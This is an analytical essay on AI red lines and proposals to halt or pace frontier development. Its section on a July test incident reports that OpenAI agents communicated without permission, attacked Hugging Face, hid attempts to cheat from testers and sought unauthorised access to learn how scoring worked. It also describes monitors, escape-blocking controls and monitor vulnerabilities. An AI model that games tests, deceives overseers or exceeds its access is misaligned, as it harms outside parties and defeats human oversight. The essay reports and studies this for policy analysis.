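Reaching the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic says in the framework that it will pursue ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically, and try to find weaknesses in its safeguards before outsiders do. Several of these projects began before November. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry make a strong argument that no thief, employee or model will cause a catastrophe, but says it cannot promise to do this alone.

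Outside review is the firmest new duty. Anthropic must have a reviewer with no financial interest in the company examine any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model. However, the framework defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the research threshold, and Anthropic based its announcement on models it does not yet have, so it could argue that the duty begins only once it has them.

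Three weeks after the announcement, Amodei revealed the training delay and the 14-day wait. Both measures address the danger the threshold describes, but the framework did not automatically require either. The threshold did not work as a red line, but it was useful as a warning if reaching it helped persuade Anthropic's leaders to act.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

It was clear without any estimation that something had gone wrong in July, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

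Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that their activity also reached one of OpenAI's research clusters. Some agents hid their attempts to cheat, and some gave up their chance of success to help the group.

No government had adopted the five red lines that Chinese and Western scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024, but the incident shows how they might have applied.

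| Proposed red line | Did the agents cross it? |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Probably. They attacked a real company on their own initiative, though people could dispute whether the harm was serious enough. |
| Deception | Partly. They hid cheating from the people who were testing them. |
| Power-seeking | Arguably. They gained access that nobody had given them, apparently to get better scores. |
| Replication and improvement | No public evidence that they did. |
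| Weapons of mass destruction | No. |

Three of the five answers depend on interpretation, even though investigators know a great deal about what the agents did. A treaty containing these lines would have needed someone with the authority to choose an interpretation. In July, OpenAI had that authority. It also decides for itself whether a model's cyberattack skill has reached the company's threshold for a halt, and nobody outside the company could have extended its two-week pause.

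The company brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their developers. Nolan reported that Redwood described the agents as seeking high scores rather than carrying out a longer-term plan. That is reassuring about the agents' motives, but their training is still a concern because OpenAI and Anthropic both trace the problem partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model can learn to earn its reward in ways its developers didn't intend.

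OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts safety staff within 30 minutes and automatically pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic, which had also had incidents, built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. The company also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

These measures did not prevent the September incident that led OpenAI to pause training again. By November the company could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to its own account in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It had also begun requiring a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored OpenAI's agents up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not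 verified this.

The UN's scientific panel warned that the traditional model of safeguards was "unravelling", but it had no power to order anything. California's attorney general has legal powers, and the state sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state claims that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Because this is an argument about negligence, the court will not have to decide whether the agents crossed a red line. The case is at an early stage, but a court, unlike an invited evaluator, can order a company to hand over evidence.

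### Prohibited practices in the European Union

The European Union has the most developed red lines in law. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain practices outright:

- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm;
- scoring people on their social behaviour so that they suffer unjustified treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from their personality or profile;
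- building face-recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using people's faces or other physical traits to infer such things as their race, religion or politics;
- live face recognition by police in public places, except in cases such as a search for an abducted child or a terrorist threat.

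The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Legislators drew these lines, and a company cannot change them when its product gets too close. National regulators enforce them, and companies can appeal to the courts.

Enforcement started slowly. Many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the regulators responsible, and the bans produced no publicly known fine in their first year. Companies may have been obeying, or nobody may have been looking hard. A case under older privacy law suggests that independent judges have much less power over companies with no staff or property in their jurisdiction. Several European regulators fined Clearview AI, an American company that had collected billions of photographs of faces, and the Dutch authority alone demanded €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that European law did not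 apply to it.

A ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images, took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It has been in force for only three days, so it is too early to say how well it works.

The amendment that added this ban also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported in July. Those duties are broader and more expensive than the ban, which legislators could agree on quickly because almost nobody defends what it forbids.

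These lines all limit uses, not capabilities. A system that reads emotions may be illegal in an office and legal in a hospital. Article 5 does not stop a developer from training a more powerful model, and it does not help if an agent escapes during a test. Its record is good evidence that a legislature can write precise prohibitions on AI, but weak evidence about limits on what frontier models can do.

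### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon

Anthropic has also tried to hold a government to red lines. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, and in early 2026 it wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Officials replied that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military operations.

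When Anthropic refused to give way in February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary could use to spy on or sabotage the military. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included similar limits.

Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

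The judges in the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. This creates a problem for any developer that wants to enforce limits after a sale. The developer needs that ability to stop a customer from crossing a red line, but a military customer may conclude that it makes the model unsafe to rely on in a war.

The Pentagon's position has some merit because an elected government, unlike a company's chief executive, answers to voters and courts for how it fights. But that argument is strongest where a law already limits the use in question, and American law leaves much unsettled about autonomous weapons and the analysis of commercially available data.

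Anthropic kept its limits and lost the government as a customer, so the limits constrained only its own product. The government did not oppose every limit of this kind, since Trump reportedly agreed with Xi in November to keep humans involved in major military operations. The government gets something in return when it agrees to a limit with a rival power, but it can easily replace a supplier that sets one.

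### Which lines held

| Line | Who drew it | Who judged | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against help with biological weapons | Anthropic | Anthropic | It added the safeguards, after narrowing the security standard |
| Pledge to pause training | Anthropic | Anthropic | It withdrew the pledge before any test |
| Doubled pace of AI progress | Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR looking on | It announced that it had met the threshold, and training continued |
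| No autonomous cyberattacks | Scientists, without legal force | Nobody with authority | A two-week partial pause, then a lawsuit |
| Banned uses in Europe | Legislators | Regulators and courts | No publicly known fines in the first year |
| Limits on military use | Anthropic | US federal courts | The Pentagon blacklisted the company, and an appeals court agreed |

The burden of complying with a red line seems to explain more of this record than who judges whether it was crossed. Companies kept the promises that required filters and paperwork. Anthropic withdrew the one that might have required it to stop, and European legislators delayed their more expensive rules while adding a popular ban. The dispute with the Pentagon is the exception, because Anthropic accepted a large loss to keep its limits on military use. But it lost one customer and some of that customer's contractors, and the loss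 did not slow its research.

Outside oversight has made some difference. Because of METR, the public learned that Anthropic was less certain in its private report than in its public statement that the speed-up was less than twofold. But METR could see only what Anthropic chose to show it, and could publish only part of that. European regulators have stronger powers but have barely used them. The American courts were asked about retaliation and security, not about whether Anthropic's limits were wise. No outside body in these cases had both full access to a frontier company and the power to stop its work.

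In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed something closer to that. Qualified outsiders would have to test the most powerful models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block or reverse a release, as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. This would take the decision away from the company that profits from the release. But power over releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test, and it would not stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one.

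## Red lines that would stop development

Developers might have to stop development to obey red lines that limit what AI is able to do. Supporters often present red lines as something governments could accept even if they would never accept a halt, which is fair for limits on how people use AI but much less fair for these capability limits.

### When a red line becomes a halt

Suppose a treaty bans any model that can do the work of a whole AI research team. That ability comes from the same training that makes a model better at coding, planning and reasoning, so a developer can't simply leave it out. Once tests suggest that the next model might be over the limit, the only sure way to comply is not to train it. When every frontier developer has reached that point, the treaty has stopped frontier development.

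A capability red line that requires developers to stop is a halt that begins when a model reaches a measured level, rather than on an agreed date. Once it begins, it has the same difficulties as any other halt. A company that crosses the line gains a lead over rivals that stop, and inspectors have to look for secret training runs and research. Investors lose the growth they paid for, and somebody has to decide when work can resume.

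The condition makes the halt easier to agree to. Suppose a government estimates a 5% chance that anyone will reach the line, and expects stopping to cost it $10 trillion. Its expected loss from signing is $500 billion. If it later raises its estimate to 90%, the expected loss becomes $9 trillion, and it may wish it had not signed. Anthropic's pledge to pause, made in 2023 and withdrawn in 2026, followed this pattern.

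Some red lines on capabilities need not stop development, because the capability depends on specific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts about biological threats out of the data used to train small language models. The models showed much less knowledge of those threats than models trained on unfiltered data, but did about as well on unrelated tasks. A developer might therefore obey a red line on biological weapons and keep training, at least until models can infer the missing knowledge. Nobody has a similar way to remove skill at hacking or AI research from a model that is good at programming.

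### Nuclear launch and self-improvement

A red line on use, such as a ban on AI control of nuclear launch, leaves capabilities free to grow. A country could train ten more generations of models without breaking the ban, and a rival that broke it would gain little. But growing capabilities can undermine the ban, because it relies on people deciding which systems an AI can reach. In July, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's computers without anyone's permission. As models get better at breaking into computers, the ban depends more and more on how well each country protects its launch systems.

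"No recursive self-improvement without human direction" sounds just as modest, since it allows AI to improve AI as long as people stay in charge. Its effect depends largely on how closely people must be involved, as with the similar line in the Beijing statement.

| Possible meaning | What it limits | Effect on frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| A person must approve the project and its goal | Very little | Almost none |
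| A person must understand and approve every change | How developers use AI in research | Slows it to the speed at which people can check the work |
| No model may be able to do the research without people | What AI is able to do | Stops it when a model gets close to that ability |

The middle version complicates the distinction between use and capability, because limiting the use of AI in AI research also slows the growth of capabilities. It shares some of a halt's problems, since a rival that ignored it would move faster and inspectors would need access to each company's research. The best test of whether a red line would stop development is probably whether it takes away something developers need to build the next model, which a ban on AI in nuclear launch does not.

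### What the main proposals would stop

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year. The statement does not say who would enforce the ban or how to recognise a breach, which probably made it easier for such different people to sign.

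Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants a ban backed by more regulation. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which he wrote with three colleagues, sets out a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would forbid AI that improves AI and AI that can break out of its environment. They would license other powerful systems, then bind one another to these rules by treaty.

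Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call adds that developers would have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

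Amodei's essay of 30 November outlines a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The first three mainly help people find out how dangerous a model is. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

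Making each new model wait before it helps with research limits how often AI can improve its successors. Suppose each model halved the time needed to build the next, starting from six months. The second step would take three months, the third six weeks, and the endless series would finish within a year. A 60-day wait would allow at most six steps a year, and a 90-day wait four. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would allow 26.

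| Proposal | Trigger | What stops | Who enforces it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | None, since it would apply at once | Development of superintelligence | Unspecified | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Miotti and colleagues' plan | Listed dangerous abilities | Development of AI with those abilities | National regulators, then a treaty body | A target of 20 years |
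| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligence, or a trait that could lead to it | Development, possession, funding and use | A new US department and the courts | Nothing |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | 10²⁵ training operations | Development of advanced AI | The same | A staffed department with rules in place |
| Amodei's speed limit | A model that advances the frontier | Its use in capabilities research | The US government | 60 to 90 days |

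### A condition that today's models may already meet

Nobody can predict which training run will produce superintelligence, so a ban has to rely on warning signs. Sanders and Casar chose two, the amount of computing power and a list of abilities, which have different weaknesses.

The limit on computing power is easy to apply but would become outdated. DeepSeek-V3 would fall below it. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a developer staying just under the limit could, after two years, match a model that once needed 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

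The list of abilities doesn't have this problem, but it may cover far too much. The summary that Sanders and Casar published three weeks before the bill defined superintelligence to include systems that match people across a broad range of tasks. According to Stan, the bill's definition is narrower and covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. That definition alone might leave today's models legal.

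The separate ban on "precursor" traits would probably stop current development. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six listed traits. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which is at least arguably evidence that current models have this capacity. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

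If the sponsors are right about today's models, the bill's condition has already been met and its red line would mean an immediate halt. It would be stricter in one respect than MIRI's draft treaty, which would let companies keep selling existing models. Reason objects that the bill would outlaw present systems for what future ones might do. Casar says it would not pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs, but a hospital that relies on a frontier model might lose access to it.

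Lawmakers often ban dangerous things before anyone has used them to cause harm. For example, nobody may stockpile plutonium without a license. The sponsors compare the prison terms they propose to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. But physicists can specify quite precisely which materials make a bomb, while AI researchers have no equally good theory of which current abilities lead to superintelligence. A limit low enough to be safe will therefore stop some harmless work too.

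The bill's penalties make developers bear that uncertainty because they apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A company that trained a larger model without knowing what it would be able to do could be taking a legal risk, even if it meant to comply. The recklessness standard would encourage companies to stop well short of the line, which is what someone worried about unpredictable training runs should want. It would also give prosecutors a great deal of discretion unless the new department published tests showing when a model was safe to build.

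### How each stop would end

Opponents of conditional halts worry that the condition for resuming may never be met, while supporters worry that officials under pressure will declare it met too soon. Either could happen under Sanders and Casar's bill. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the new department empty, or shorten it by filling them with people who would write weak rules within months.

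Sanders's earlier bill has a similar problem. In March he proposed a moratorium on building new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). A later Congress could restart construction by passing a weak law and claiming that it protects the public.

Scientific consensus is harder to manufacture than public buy-in, but it is also harder to recognise. Experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is, and the *Statement on Superintelligence* doesn't say how many of them must be convinced that superintelligence is safe before the ban is lifted. If a few experts who will never be convinced could block the decision, the ban might last forever. If a simple majority were enough, companies that employ a large share of the world's AI researchers could influence the result.

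A fixed waiting period avoids these arguments because nobody has to judge whether 60 days have passed, but it ends regardless of what people learn in the meantime. A sensible compromise would set a minimum wait and let an outside body extend it if a model failed tests already specified in law. Companies would then know what they had to show, and would find it harder to persuade a regulator to change the standard just as a valuable model was ready.

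### When only one country stops

A national ban could move dangerous work abroad. Some people in the technology industry have told Casar they oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Roll Call quotes his reply that voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument for a law, but it doesn't address what Chinese companies would do.

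The bill's better answer is for the United States to seek a worldwide ban and use export controls in the meantime. Most of the world's AI chips are in America, and nobody could quickly rebuild that capacity elsewhere. But researchers can emigrate more easily, and a thief can copy a model's weights in hours. Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind, so an American ban would allow time for negotiations, though probably not enough to solve a 20-year problem.

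Amodei uses a similar argument to defend his speed limit. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei says the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He asks Congress to pass the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose.

His speed limit still gets criticism from both directions. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI will need six more generations to become overwhelmingly capable once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would then add a delay of 84 days, though Gould and Bostock's estimates suggest the real delay would probably be shorter.

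People who fear China have more reason to object to the longer wait. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would lead to a 126-day delay. If China did not slow down at all, that delay would use up about 69% of a six-month American lead or 35% of a 12-month one.

On these numbers, no waiting period can satisfy both groups, because giving safety researchers the extra year or two that Amodei wants would use up even a 12-month lead. That would change only if the United States lengthened its lead or China slowed down too.

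### Building the ability to stop first

Barnett and Scher's "Off Switch" is a way to prepare for a halt without deciding yet whether to have one. It would require technical means, such as records of where AI chips are and what they are being used for, and legal powers to order a stop. Governments would also need institutions with enough expertise to use both. Carlsmith makes a similar proposal and calls it "building the brakes".

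The strongest reason to start early is that the best monitoring tools may arrive too late if governments wait for a clear warning. Scher and colleagues expect robust devices for monitoring chips to take two to five years, while Mowshowitz thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Even human inspectors need training and legal access.

Brakes could also make an agreement easier to reach. Carlsmith gives an example of an assurance game in which the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if the rival also rushes, but raises it by 40 if the rival waits. You would therefore want good evidence about the rival's plans, and a promise to wait is weak evidence if the rival's government cannot stop its own companies.

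Carlsmith admits that this works only if both sides believe in the danger. A government that dismisses the risk of extinction will go ahead anyway, and may not want a joint slowdown at all. He is more hopeful about regulation within one country, where the government already has the authority to bind every company. No such authority exists over countries, and he isn't sure that creating one would be wise.

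His main concern about international restraint is that it could concentrate power. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, for example, a president who could switch off Anthropic's data centres would have had a much more powerful threat than the loss of government business. A law could reduce this risk by requiring a judge's approval and limiting the grounds for a stop, though both safeguards would slow the government down in an emergency.

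A switch that allowed only a complete shutdown would also be a poor tool because it would block much of the research on AI safety, which needs powerful models and many chips. Time gained by stopping is useful mainly if researchers can spend it on that work. Carlsmith wants restraint that leaves room for it, and he disagrees with campaigners who think the AI safety community should more or less give up technical work and devote itself to stopping AI.

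The ability to stop could also make leaders careless. They may let development go further because they believe they can end it at any time, then hesitate when stopping would cost trillions of dollars. Agreeing on a trigger in advance would help, but governments would then have to settle when to stop, a question that an off switch lets them postpone. For now, postponing it is politically useful. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for a similar ability to stop and won support from both people who want an indefinite ban and people who would oppose one.

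### Prospects in December 2026

Sanders and Casar's bill will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January. A few employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported it in a personal capacity, but even some groups that campaign on AI risk withheld their support. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

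Casar now has a narrower plan. The day after METR published its findings on Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. In an interview released on 11 November, he said a "skinny bill" on that subject should be a priority for the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Cross-party support is plausible, since Sanders and Bannon already both oppose data centres, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted. But Reason reports that when the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar referred to the September bill, which uses the term once and never defines it.

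Miotti's treaty is further off. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI, but Britain's only company at the front of the field, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American firm. Neither the United States nor China has offered to negotiate a ban on superintelligence.

Parts of Amodei's plan already exist. California requires risk assessments, New York will require them from January, and Anthropic already uses outside evaluators. Amodei notes that the accord Trump signed with AI companies in September recommends similar evaluators across the industry. The speed limit exists only as Anthropic's own 14-day experiment. Amodei calls his outline early, and he wants any federal law to leave states free to go further.

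He and Casar disagree about whether AI development should stop, but both want the next Congress to restrict recursive self-improvement. The most obvious compromise is a legally enforced waiting period. Democrats will control both houses, so they could probably bring one to a vote. Trump could veto it, though, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house.
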